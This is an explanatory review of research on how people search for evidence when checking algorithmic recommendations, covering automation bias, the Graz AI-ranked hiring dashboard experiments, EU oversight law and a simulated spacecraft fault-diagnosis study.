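# How People Search for Information When They Check Algorithmic Recommendations, and What It Does to Their Decisions

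## What checking a recommendation involves and how search is measured

An algorithmic *recommendation* is an answer, ranking, diagnosis or alert that a computer system proposes and a person may accept or change. Software ranks job applicants, marks suspicious areas on X-ray images, warns doctors about drugs that clash and answers questions in a chat window, and someone has to decide how far to trust each result. *Check the box!* (2023), a hiring experiment from the University of Graz, notes that researchers have studied this problem mainly in aviation and medicine, but have also found it in military systems, process control and quality control. Much of their work concerns what people look up before they decide. It is hard to determine whether looking up more improves decisions or only accompanies better ones, and why some people read everything and still accept a wrong answer. Reading also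 takes time, and the benefit does not always justify it.

A recruiter must choose one of ten applicants to interview. A program has ranked and scored them, and she can open each applicant's file. Her *search* is whatever she looks up in those files before deciding. If she invites the top-ranked applicant based on the list alone, she does *no search*. If she opens the first three files and chooses among those applicants, she does *partial search*. Partial search often follows the algorithm's order, so a good applicant ranked eighth goes unread. In *systematic search*, she reads the same relevant facts, such as work history and test results, for all ten applicants. She can skip their hobbies if those have no bearing on the job. Some recommendations have no rival options to compare. If a program identifies a stuck valve as the cause of falling pressure in a tank, systematic search means reading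 every gauge that could show whether the valve is really at fault.

*Coverage* is how evenly a reviewer spreads her looks over the options, and *depth* is how much detail she opens on them. If the recruiter makes 20 looks in all, two at each of the ten applicants is perfectly even coverage, and the standard deviation of looks per applicant is zero. If she instead makes eight, six, four and two looks at the top four applicants and none at the other six, the standard deviation is about 2.8. A recruiter who opens only the summary page of all ten files has even coverage but little depth, while one who reads only two files, from end to end, has uneven coverage but more depth.

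Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM* (human resource management), make nearly the same distinction between "search coverage" and "search intensity". Their "intensity" is broader than depth, because they call a search shallow if it takes in few details or few applicants. A reviewer who leaves most applicants' profiles unopened will therefore tend to score low on both measures, so some of the statistical link between them may come from how they are defined.

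### Accuracy and over-reliance

*Decision quality* is how close the final decision comes to the correct one, by a standard set beforehand. In a hiring experiment, for example, the researcher can write the applications so that one applicant clearly fits the job best. How well participants think they did is a separate measure. *Over-reliance* means accepting recommendations that are wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting recommendations that are right. Decision quality can fall even when over-reliance falls.

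Suppose an algorithm makes 100 recommendations and 90 of them are right. A reviewer who accepts them all without reading anything gets 90 right and catches none of the errors. A second reviewer checks the recommendations and corrects 6 of the 10 errors, but she also overturns 8 right answers, so she gets 82 + 6 = 88 right. She is less accurate than the first reviewer, even though she accepted only 4 wrong recommendations and he accepted 10. A third reviewer who corrects 5 errors and overturns 5 right answers gets 90 right, the same as the first.

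| Reviewer | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Right answers overturned (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Catches 6 errors, overturns 8 right answers | 4 | 8 | 88 |
| Catches 5 errors, overturns 5 right answers | 5 | 5 | 90 |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would rate the top and bottom reviewers as equals.

Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *u* the share of right ones that she overturns. Her accuracy is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, and accepting everything gives *p*, so checking raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*c* exceeds *pu*. At *p* = 0.9, *c* must be more than nine times *u*. The reviewer who scored 88 overturned about 9% of the right answers and corrected 60% of the errors, but she needed to correct more than 80% to do better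 than accepting everything. If the algorithm is right 99 times in 100, *c* must be more than 99 times *u*.

Her 88 is still better than her colleague's 90 if letting a wrong answer through does over a third more harm than overturning a right one. (This comparison leaves out the effort of checking, which has its own models.) The calculation also assumes that she replaces every error she catches with the right answer. This happens automatically in a yes-or-no decision, but with ten applicants, she may reject the wrong applicant and then pick another wrong one.

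The example covers *commission errors*, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates omission errors with driving, including the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Omission errors are hard to count outside a laboratory because there is no recommendation to mark as wrong, so an investigator needs some other way of knowing where the problems were.

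### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search and judgement. *Complacency* is checking a system less than the task requires because one expects it to be right. Researchers can count how often people accept wrong recommendations, but they have to infer automation bias and complacency, and those inferences can be wrong. A recruiter might read all ten files carefully, find two applicants evenly matched and use the ranking to choose between them. If the ranking is wrong, her choice counts as over-reliance even though she used her own judgement throughout. Another recruiter might be complacent and leave the files unopened for a month, yet make no errors because the ranking happens to be right every time.

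Kahn and colleagues add that in severe cases people keep believing a system's output despite contrary evidence. In their example, a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Despite substantial evidence of faults in the software, those who relied on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves, so it is not clear that more information would have helped. Kahn and colleagues also describe the opposite failing, attributing the harm in a case involving Aegis, a US Navy combat system, to a bias against the automation.

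### How researchers observe search

Clicks are the easiest trace of a search to record. An experimenter puts the evidence behind links or tabs, and the software logs which pages a participant opens, in what order and how often. Malin and colleagues built a mock hiring dashboard of this kind, with an AI ranking of applicants and information at several levels of detail, and let participants explore it freely. Researchers can work out coverage and depth from such a log. But the log doesn't capture what participants read without clicking, so a person who studies the overview for ten minutes and one who glances at it produce the same empty log. The layout may also change the behaviour under study. Because each click takes a little effort, people may look up less on a screen that hides the evidence than they would with ten paper files open on a desk. Repeated clicks are also hard to interpret,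 since someone who opens the same file three times may be comparing it with others or may have forgotten what was in it.

The software can also record how long each page stays open, which separates a two-second glance from a two-minute read. But this viewing time includes any time the participant spends looking away, and an experienced recruiter needs less time than a student to take in the same page. A bar chart also takes less time to read than the twenty test answers behind it, so a researcher who compares viewing times across two designs may be measuring how much text each one contains.

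Eye tracking measures where people look more directly. A camera follows the pupils, and a program calculates where on the screen the gaze rests and for how long. The method is most useful when all the evidence is visible at once, as in an X-ray image, and there is nothing to click. It needs equipment and calibration, which tends to keep samples small. It also records only the centre of gaze, so it misses what people notice at the edge of their vision. People can also look at a spot while thinking about something else.

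The most serious weakness, shared by all three methods, is that people may open a page without understanding it. In experiments with a simulated spacecraft, participants called up the reading that contradicted a recommendation, failed to take it in, and accepted the recommendation anyway. A researcher can test for understanding by asking people afterwards what a page contained, or by planting an error that only someone who had understood the page could correct. The second test is more convincing, but it uses the decision to judge the search, so the researcher cannot use the same data to find out whether the search improved the decision.

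Even with better instruments, researchers cannot tell whether search improves decisions if participants choose for themselves how much to look up. Conscientious participants may open more files and also judge them better, so search and decision quality would rise together even if the extra files contributed nothing. To isolate the effect of search, an experimenter has to assign it, for instance by locking some files for one group and requiring another group to open them.

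### Even search, shortcuts and two routes of thought

Decision researchers classified searches long before anyone used AI to rank applicants. In a *compensatory* search, a person gathers the same facts about every option, so she can weigh an applicant's weak degree against long experience. A *non-compensatory* search is uneven and relies on shortcuts. For example, a recruiter who requires a driving licence rejects everyone without one and doesn't read the rest of their files. Drawing on this research, Malin and colleagues expected people who search evenly to use more elaborate decision rules, and people who search unevenly to save effort, leave information unused and overlook good options.

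The distinction corresponds roughly to systematic and partial search. The match is loose because people can search evenly without weighing anything. A recruiter who looks up a single exam grade for all ten applicants and picks the highest has searched evenly but made no trade-offs. Uneven search can also be reasonable. For example, the licence rule is sensible if the job involves driving a van.

The source of the shortcut seems to matter more. The licence rule is the recruiter's own. If she reads the top three files because the program put them on top, she is relying on the algorithm to determine where she looks, and an error in the ranking will lead her away from the evidence that would reveal it. Malin and colleagues connect this with *status quo bias*, the preference for an option that is already selected. They cite experiments by Geng (2016) in which people spent more time examining the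 default option and less on the alternatives. A ranking has no default, strictly speaking, but people may well treat its first entry as one.

*Check the box!* uses the Elaboration Likelihood Model to explain why the same recruiter might read closely one day and skim the next. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the model in 1986 to explain how people respond to persuasion, and it describes two routes. On the central route, people think through the information thoroughly and systematically. On the peripheral route, they decide quickly from a cue, such as the speaker's status or, for the recruiter, the fact that the program ranked a candidate first. People tend to take the peripheral route when they are short of time or the information is scarce or ambiguous, and the central route when they have time and a personal interest in the outcome. On this account, automation bias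 is peripheral processing with the recommendation as the cue.

The account leads to testable predictions. Warning people that the system makes mistakes should lower its credibility and so prompt more scrutiny. Making people answerable for the result should also prompt more scrutiny. Malin and colleagues take the explanation from a related theory by Shelly Chaiken and co-workers, in which people examine evidence until they feel sure enough, and responsibility raises how sure they want to be. The account's weak point is that researchers don't observe which route a person takes but infer it from clicks and minutes, and a bored participant can click through every file on the peripheral route. Careful thought can also be biased, if a reviewer reads all ten files mainly for reasons to agree with the ranking.

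### The legal duty to review

In the European Union, it matters legally whether someone reads a file or approves it unread. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise, though in the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention. *Check the box!* sides with legal scholars who hold that oversight requires active assessment and that passive approval is not enough, which counts against an employer who argues that a recruiter's click on "approve" makes the decision a human one. Member states have agreed a position on amending the GDPR, but talks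 await the European Parliament's own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. An earlier compromise draft had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, as the digital-rights group EDRi notes in *The Digital Omnibus*. The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including hiring tools. Its Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output and to "remain aware" of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the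 Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws of Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 14 does not specify how much evidence a reviewer must open, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists a clear standard for "effective" oversight among the problems still to be solved.

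## Students choosing job applicants from an AI-ranked dashboard

Researchers at the University of Graz asked 93 people to act as recruiters using a hiring dashboard and recorded every click. They reported the results in two papers, *Check the box!* and a later one by Malin and colleagues. Neither paper mentions shared participants, but the sample size, average age (23, with a standard deviation of 3.89), mix of students and dashboard all match. The papers therefore almost certainly describe the same experiment, and agreement between them doesn't count as replication.

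### The task and the dashboard

Each participant chose applicants for two posts, first head of a marketing department and then branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, they had a printed job description and at most ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants and rank those five. The researchers had made five of the ten applicants better suited to the job than the rest, and participants scored one point for each of those five they chose. Someone choosing at random would average 2.5 points.

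The dashboard had three levels. The first was a single page listing all ten applicants, with the AI's rating of each and a few keywords from their CVs. Clicking on an applicant opened the second level, which gave an overview of that person's education, work experience and personality, with further pages of charts comparing the applicant with the job's requirements. The third level was a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's questions about personality. The dashboard was a clickable mock-up with no working AI, which the researchers built so that everyone would see the same information. Participants believed an AI had produced that information.

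For each post, the researchers planted three errors in the ranking. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third applicant because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only on the second level.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three sets of instructions and one of two displays, in a 3 × 2 design. A control group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they must check all the relevant information before deciding. A third group read instead that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The first page showed half the participants a single percentage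 score for each applicant and showed the other half separate ratings out of five for education, abilities and personality.

Nine in ten participants were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and only ten had any experience of human resources. The two papers disagree about how professionals would differ. *Check the box!* cites research in which experienced people rely less on such systems, while Malin and colleagues cite research in which experience makes status quo bias worse. The researchers removed four people who finished both tasks unusually fast. They probably opened very little of the available information, so the remaining sample may understate how common it is to decide without looking at it.

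### Three ways of searching

Malin and colleagues used the click logs to sort the *decision paths* by hand. This was their term for everything a participant opened while making one selection. The 93 participants made two selections each, producing 186 paths.

In 31 paths, the participant never opened any applicant's details. The paper calls this "no information search", and it also counts as no search in this report. Thirteen people did this for both posts and five for the first post only. Nobody searched for the first post but not the second, so there is no sign that people grew complacent, though two tasks in one sitting gave them little time to do so.

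The paper divides the other 155 paths into "heterogeneous" and "homogeneous" coverage. In heterogeneous coverage, one or a few applicants get most of the views, which is close to partial search. In homogeneous coverage, the views are spread equally across all applicants, which is close to systematic search. The match is imperfect because the labels reflect only how often people looked at each applicant, not what they looked for. A participant who reads all ten profiles and then goes back three times to the two she can't decide between has heterogeneous coverage, even though she searched systematically.

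None of the participants who decided without searching made an error-free selection. Malin and colleagues do not report the comparable figure for those who searched, but the average scores in *Check the box!* allow a rough minimum to be calculated. If everyone picked five applicants and both papers count errors in the same way, the scores imply about 133 wrong picks across the 186 selections. At least 31 of these were in the 31 selections made without search. That leaves at most 102 for the other 155 selections, so at least 53 of them, about a third, contained no error.

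Searchers did better, but the task almost guaranteed it. The evidence of the planted errors was on pages that non-searchers never opened, so they could avoid the errors only by luck. A more useful benchmark would be the score from copying the dashboard's top five. Neither paper reports that score, so we can't tell how many points searching added compared with following the ranking, or whether it led some participants to reject good recommendations.

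### Uneven search and worse choices

Among participants who searched, those who divided their views more evenly among the applicants chose better. Malin and colleagues measured coverage as a standard deviation, so a higher figure means a less even search. They excluded the 31 paths without search, because someone who opens nothing has viewed all ten applicants equally often and would count as perfectly even. They measured decision quality as the share of a participant's picks that were right, from 0 to 1. In a regression on the remaining 155 paths, the coefficient of coverage on decision quality was −1.039 (*p* = 0.004).

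The size of that coefficient is hard to interpret. The paper describes the measure as the standard deviation of the number of views per applicant. By that definition, the uneven recruiter in the earlier example, who spent 20 looks on four of the ten applicants, scores 2.8. Her predicted decision quality would then be almost three points below that of a perfectly even searcher, but the whole scale spans only one point. The researchers probably used each applicant's share of the total views instead. On that assumption, she scores 0.14, and the model predicts that her decision quality will be about 0.15 lower than the even searcher's, or about 0.7 more wrong picks out of five. That would be a substantial difference, since the average participant made less than one wrong pick.

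Coverage leaves most of the variation in decision quality unexplained. Together with gender, the instructions and the display, it accounts for about 11% (R-squared = 0.113). Judging by the reported test statistic, coverage accounts for between 5% and 6% of the variation that the other factors don't explain. The analysis seems to treat the 155 paths as independent, although they come from only 80 people. Two selections by the same person are likely to resemble each other, so the *p*-value is probably too low.

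Malin and colleagues then tested whether people who searched evenly chose better because they also opened more pages. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between two variables is accounted for by a third. People who searched evenly did open more second-level pages, and people who opened more of those pages chose better. When second-level views were added to the model, the coefficient of coverage shrank from −1.039 to −0.744. Second-level views account for the difference of −0.295, a little over a quarter of the total, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.618 to −0.076) excludes zero. The same analysis found no clear indirect effect through third-level views, with an estimate of 0.043 and an interval from −0.148 to 0.300.

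This surprised the authors, who suggest that participants were short of time or overloaded by the detail in the transcripts. They conclude that people need information that the system has already partly prepared. But the design of the task offers a simpler explanation. The planted errors concerned missing requirements and an unrecognised title, and the evidence for them was on the second level. The transcripts covered personality, so reading them gave participants more detail but no evidence of these errors.

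*Check the box!* shows the same pattern with simpler statistics, correlating each participant's number of correct choices with time spent, clicks made and pages visited at each level. The first figure in each cell is for the marketing post and the second is for the psychosocial facility.

| Where participants looked | Time spent | Clicks | Pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second level, overview | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
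| Second level, details | 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.49 / 0.34 |
| Third level, transcripts | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.22 |

All the second-level correlations are statistically significant, as are two of the six for the transcripts (0.23 and 0.22, both for the second post). The largest correlation, 0.49, corresponds to about 24% of the variation in scores. These figures cover all 93 participants, including those who opened nothing and were very unlikely to score full marks. Part of each correlation may therefore reflect the difference between people who searched and people who didn't, and that part would not show much about whether someone who already searches would gain from searching more.

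### Warnings and responsibility notices

The warning about errors made people check more on some measures. For the first post, the warned group visited 15.2 second-level detail pages on average, against 8.3 in the control group. For the second post, they spent 32 seconds on the transcripts, against 15, and also clicked more and visited more pages there. These four differences were the only significant ones in 18 comparisons (three measures at three kinds of page for two posts). Warned participants spent less time than the control group on the second-level overview pages, 121 seconds against 234 for the first post and 244 against 285 for the second, although neither difference was significant. These averages contradict the statement in *Check the box!* that warned participants tended to check more on every measure.

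The warned group did not choose significantly better than the control group. They averaged 4.39 correct choices for each post, while the controls averaged 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. This may be partly because the only significant increases in checking for the second post were in the transcripts, which could not have helped students find the planted errors.

Warned participants rated their own performance higher than unwarned participants did (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72). But two of the four questions behind this rating were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. Participants who opened more pages will score higher on those questions whether or not their choices were good.

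Malin and colleagues report a different result for the warning. In their regression it has a positive coefficient of 0.054, about a quarter of an applicant in five, and this is statistically significant. Several differences between the analyses could produce the discrepancy:

- **Sample.** *Check the box!* compares everyone who received each instruction. The regression leaves out all selections made without search. A warning can't improve the choices of people who ignore it and open nothing, so including them dilutes any benefit.
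- **Outcome.** *Check the box!* counts correct choices from 0 to 5, while the regression uses the share of picks that were not wrong. Someone who picked only four applicants, all suitable, would score 4 out of 5 on one measure and 100% on the other.
- **Model.** The regression combines both posts and compares people with equally even coverage, the same gender and the same display. *Check the box!* tests each post separately.

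The comparison in *Check the box!* is the better test of the warning because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. The warning may have affected who searched. If it persuaded some reluctant people to open a few files, the searchers in the warned group are a different mix of people from those in the control group, and comparing them no longer isolates the warning's effect.

The two estimates are also closer than they look. With about 30 people in each group, the data for the first post are compatible with anything from 0.1 fewer correct choices to 0.7 more, and a benefit of 0.25 is well within that range. So the experiment doesn't show whether warnings help, although Malin and colleagues cite *Check the box!* as earlier evidence that they improve decisions. In Malin and colleagues' own analysis, neither instruction changed the strength of the link between even coverage and decision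 quality.

The responsibility notice, which quoted the GDPR, had no detectable effect on checking or on correct choices. Participants had taken it in, since they agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 out of 5). *Check the box!* had predicted an effect because accountability had increased checking in flight simulations. It offers two explanations. Responsibility may help only when people must answer for how they decide, and the notice stressed responsibility for the decision itself. The control group may also have felt answerable already, because people in a laboratory expect the researchers to evaluate them. The result matters to any employer who hopes to meet the duty of oversight by adding a paragraph to the user manual.

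The display made little difference to the choices. Participants who saw a single percentage score instead of three ratings spent less time on the first page (106 seconds versus 181 for the first post), but they searched about as much elsewhere and chose about as well. *Check the box!* concludes that designers should avoid condensed scores. The results hardly support this, because three ratings naturally take longer to read and the extra reading brought no significant gain.

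### Whether searching caused the better choices

The researchers assigned the instructions and the display, but participants decided for themselves how much to search. The regression adjusts for gender, the instructions and the display, but not for ability or motivation, which could account for part of the link. *Check the box!* measured conscientiousness and adjusted some of its comparisons between groups for it, but the correlations in the table are unadjusted. Good judgement could also lead to more searching. A participant who notices that a highly rated applicant lacks the required degree has a reason to distrust the ranking and open more files.

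Some of the link must still be causal, because in this task a participant who never opens the page that contradicts the ranking can't use it to correct an error. We don't know how much people gain from searching beyond the few pages that matter, or whether those who searched little would have done better if made to search more.

The warning is the closest the experiment came to assigning search, because it pushed a randomly chosen group to look at more. It didn't raise scores, but the push was too weak to show whether searching more improves decisions. In the regression models, the warning was associated with about 14 more second-level views, and each view with a gain of roughly 0.001 in decision quality. Even if all of that gain were causal, 14 extra views would raise decision quality by only about 0.014, or 0.07 of an applicant out of five. Thirty people per group is too few to detect an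 effect that small.

The scores also left little room for improvement. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so most participants had at most one error to correct. *Check the box!* acknowledges that the task was rather simple and that careless use of the system might do more damage with more applicants and a heavier workload. The score also combines two kinds of mistake. A participant loses a point for accepting an overrated applicant, which is over-reliance, but also for replacing a suitable applicant whom the dashboard had rated correctly with an unsuitable one. Neither paper separates the two, so the experiment measures decision quality but not the rate of over-reliance.

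### What a group without AI would add

Every participant in Graz saw an AI ranking, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking improved or worsened their decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, lists people working alone first among the groups that a useful experiment should compare. It also describes a field study of a candidate recommender at the company Jobindex. The study covered 41,390 jobs over 17 months and tracked recruiters' trust, use of the system and success at the task. According to the review, this is direct evidence about how recruiters work with an algorithm, but not about how well the people they hire perform in the long run.

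An earlier German experiment, reported in *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020), did include a group without AI. In each of five rounds, 122 participants listened to recordings of six applicants for a sales job introducing themselves, then chose one. One group saw an automated ranking before the recordings, another saw it after making a first choice, and a third never saw one. The groups did not differ significantly in performance or speed. Those who saw the ranking after their first choice were more satisfied with their decisions, perhaps because it matched that choice 84% of the time. But the ranking was always right, so participants had no errors to catch, and by the last two rounds almost everyone chose one of the best applicants.

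Each recording in that experiment lasted about a minute, so hearing all six took about six minutes. By the fifth round, all three groups were deciding in about four and a half minutes on average. Even people who had never seen a ranking were apparently skipping recordings, possibly because they had learned what a good applicant sounded like. Partial search therefore can't always be attributed to the algorithm.

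Experiments with faulty advice show the harm more clearly. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five personnel-selection experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Incorrect advice led to worse decisions, and explaining the advice did not prevent this. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people showed little bias when they chose between applicants without AI. When a simulated AI made severely biased recommendations, people's choices matched them about 90% of the time. The Graz design lacks this comparison with unaided choices, but the Washington result concerns bias in who gets picked and does not show what participants read beforehand.

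### Looking longest at the top of the list

Malin and colleagues also identified the applicant whose second- and third-level pages each participant opened most often. This was the top-ranked applicant for 36 participants in the first post and 20 in the second. If rank had made no difference, each of the ten applicants would have been opened most often by fewer than ten participants. The applicants ranked eighth to tenth got the least attention. Malin and colleagues interpret this pattern as status quo bias.

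Participants may have had good reasons to focus on the top-ranked applicants. They had to pick five applicants and put them in order, which meant comparing the strongest ones closely. The ranking was also right about seven of the ten, so applicants near the top were more likely to deserve a place, and it makes sense for a recruiter with ten minutes to start there. The strategy fails only if she doesn't get far enough down the list to find the underrated applicant. The count doesn't show whether that happened, because it records only each person's favourite page, not whether they opened the others.

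People may also have used the first applicant on the list to try out an unfamiliar dashboard. That applicant's lead shrank from 36 cases to 20 once people knew how the dashboard worked, although everyone filled the posts in the same order, so differences between the applicants could also explain the drop. In any case, status quo bias concerns what people choose, and neither paper reports whether those who looked longest at the top-ranked applicant were more likely to accept the overrated ones.

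The experiment would have needed an unranked list, or a ranked one that participants didn't attribute to an AI, to separate the AI's influence from the ordinary habit of reading from the top. No direct replication of the Graz experiment appears to have been published, but *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this comparison. Its 142 participants, recruited online, shortlisted one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20, for ten different jobs. Half read that an AI had selected the candidates, and the other half read nothing about where the list came from.

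Mentioning the AI made almost no difference. Participants took 24% of their picks from the bottom half of the list when they knew about the AI and 25% when they did not. People evidently favor the top of a list whether or not they think an AI ranked it, so the Graz pattern may have little to do with trust in AI. The test isn't conclusive, since people may assume that any list of candidates is sorted by merit. Fabris and colleagues also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience who did not know how their list had been ordered, and most assumed it was sorted by experience or matching skills.

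How much the candidates differed in suitability mattered more. When they differed widely, students made 18% of their picks from the bottom half of the ranking, as one would expect if the weaker candidates were there. When Fabris and colleagues designed all the candidates to be about equally suitable, the figure was 31%. That is still well below the 50% expected if position had no influence, and merit can explain little of the gap.

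The researchers also varied how hard it was to search. Some participants saw full profiles, while others saw summaries and had to click for the rest. With full profiles, 27% of picks came from the bottom half, against 22% with summaries. Because the researchers assigned the layout at random, this is evidence that a single extra click changes whom people choose. The experiment measured where the picks came from and how they were divided between European and non-European candidates, but it didn't score them as right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether people chose better with full profiles. The result also suggests that the Graz dashboard, which put all the useful information behind a click, may have encouraged the uneven search that its designers recorded.

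### The proposal to remove the ranking

Malin and colleagues recommend that hiring systems stop ranking applicants and present them in random order, or as an unordered set of preferred candidates. They are confident that this would reduce status quo bias, but they did not test it. Their evidence supports only the claim that attention follows rank. It doesn't show that people without a ranking would read more evenly, or choose better if they did. Some might open only the first few files in the random order, in which case they would lose the information in the ranking and gain nothing.

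Removing the ranking also has a drawback when there are too many applicants to read in one sitting. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV-sorting tool built for academic hiring, points out that committees otherwise read in alphabetical order or by date of submission, so strong candidates at the bottom of the pile get "read last by tired eyes". The tool's developers kept the ranking but limited it to proposing a reading order. The committee still reads every file and makes every decision.

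This arrangement depends on the committee reading the whole list and on the ranking reflecting merit. In the audit, sorting 300 artificial CVs by length put every top-tier candidate first, because the program that generated them wrote longer CVs for stronger candidates. A ranking can therefore look excellent in testing for reasons unrelated to merit, and a committee that stopped reading halfway down would be unlikely to notice.

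## Operators diagnosing faults in a simulated spacecraft

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology trained engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, with an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis for each fault. The students had to click on a gauge to read it, so the software recorded which evidence each of them viewed before accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. The psychologists scored this evidence against a list of what a full check required. In the Graz hiring dashboard study, researchers counted the pages people opened but didn't score them against such a list.

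### The simulator and the aid

The simulation, AutoCAMS, has five subsystems, which control oxygen, cabin pressure (through the nitrogen supply), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They run by themselves until a part fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a version with nine possible faults, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. For example, a valve could block, leak or stick open, or a sensor could break.

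When a fault occurs, a red alarm light comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to work out the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which someone has to keep the affected subsystem stable. The light turns green if the repair was right. Otherwise it stays red, and she has to control the subsystem by hand until she finds the right repair. Meanwhile, she has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. These side tasks give her a reason to spend less time on checking.

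The aid comes in three versions, all of which display a diagnosis when the alarm comes on. The simplest does nothing else. The second also lists the steps the operator should take, and the most automated version carries out those steps once the operator confirms the diagnosis.

Before using the aid, the students in the 2012 paper's first experiment spent a four-and-a-half-hour session practising how to find and manage every fault by hand, and all of them passed a test on the procedures. The aid was always right while they practised with it, but the researchers told them that it was not perfectly reliable and that they must check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

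### One fault from alarm to repair

In one of the group's experiments, the aid proposed a wrong diagnosis that an operator could refute by reading the nitrogen flow. When the alarm came on, the aid named a fault that would leave nitrogen flowing at its standard rate. An operator who clicked on the flow meter saw the reading for ten seconds. The flow was much lower than standard, which didn't fit the diagnosis.

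She now knows that the aid is wrong, but not what has broken. Some faults look so alike that she can tell them apart only by comparing two readings, so she opens other gauges. Then she rejects the diagnosis and orders a different repair. If she had confirmed the diagnosis, the aid would normally have ordered the wrong repair and the light would have stayed red.

For every fault, the researchers had worked out which steps an operator needs to verify the diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults require two readings, and those of medium complexity require three or four. The hardest require two readings and two interventions, in which the operator changes something in the system to see which of two possible faults is present. An operator's score is the share of these steps that she completes between the alarm and her first repair order. If she opens three of four necessary gauges, she scores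 75%. A score of 100% is *complete verification*, and anything lower is *incomplete verification*. The Berlin group treats incomplete verification as a sign of complacency, following earlier work that judged operators against an optimal pattern of sampling.

Complete verification is a strict form of systematic search, but as a measure it can underrate a good operator. She needs all the readings to confirm a diagnosis, but one contradictory reading may be enough to show that it's wrong. If she stops there and correctly guesses the real fault, her successful check is scored as incomplete. The measure can also overrate her, because she gets full credit for opening a gauge even if she doesn't take in the reading.

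### Harder checks, more skipped steps

Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to four groups of 14. Three groups each had one version of the aid, and the fourth always worked without one. The session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups had their aid in the middle three.

Students with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of the regular faults correctly, while the unaided group averaged 91% over the same three blocks. The aided students also found faults faster and reported a lighter workload.

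On average, the students completed 93.5% of the necessary steps, and this figure did not fall from block to block. But they opened fewer and fewer of the gauges that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues consider this sensible, because the students had learned which readings they could do without. If the researchers had only counted clicks, they might have mistaken this for growing complacency.

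The students skipped more steps when the check was harder. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium complexity and 91.1% for the hardest. Every student dealt with all three levels, so differences between people can't explain the trend. But the type of step may explain part of it, because only the hardest faults required interventions. On those faults, students with the most automated aid skipped more steps than the other two groups. Most of them opened the gauges but left out the interventions.

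Manzey and colleagues point out that this group never had to carry out control actions after ordering a repair, and may have carried the habit over to its checks. These students also ordered a correct repair sooner, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other aided groups, although all three groups had received the same diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), by contrast, participants spent more time checking when the aid acted by itself unless they vetoed it. But they had a fixed interval for the veto, so they couldn't save time by confirming early. People may check more when approving quickly doesn't save them time.

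### Following a wrong diagnosis

The fourth block contained a seventh fault, for which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. It had correctly diagnosed all 18 earlier faults. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the fault correctly. Because students were randomly assigned to groups, the difference is good evidence that the wrong advice caused most of these errors.

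Loss of skill probably doesn't explain why many of the aided students missed this fault while a wrong answer was on the screen. When the aided students went back to diagnosing faults by hand in the last block, they were about as accurate as in the first block, and faster.

Over-reliance was common at the one fault where it could occur, but aided students still made more correct diagnoses overall. In the three middle blocks, they diagnosed an average of about 18.6 of the 19 faults correctly, compared with about 17.3 for unaided students.

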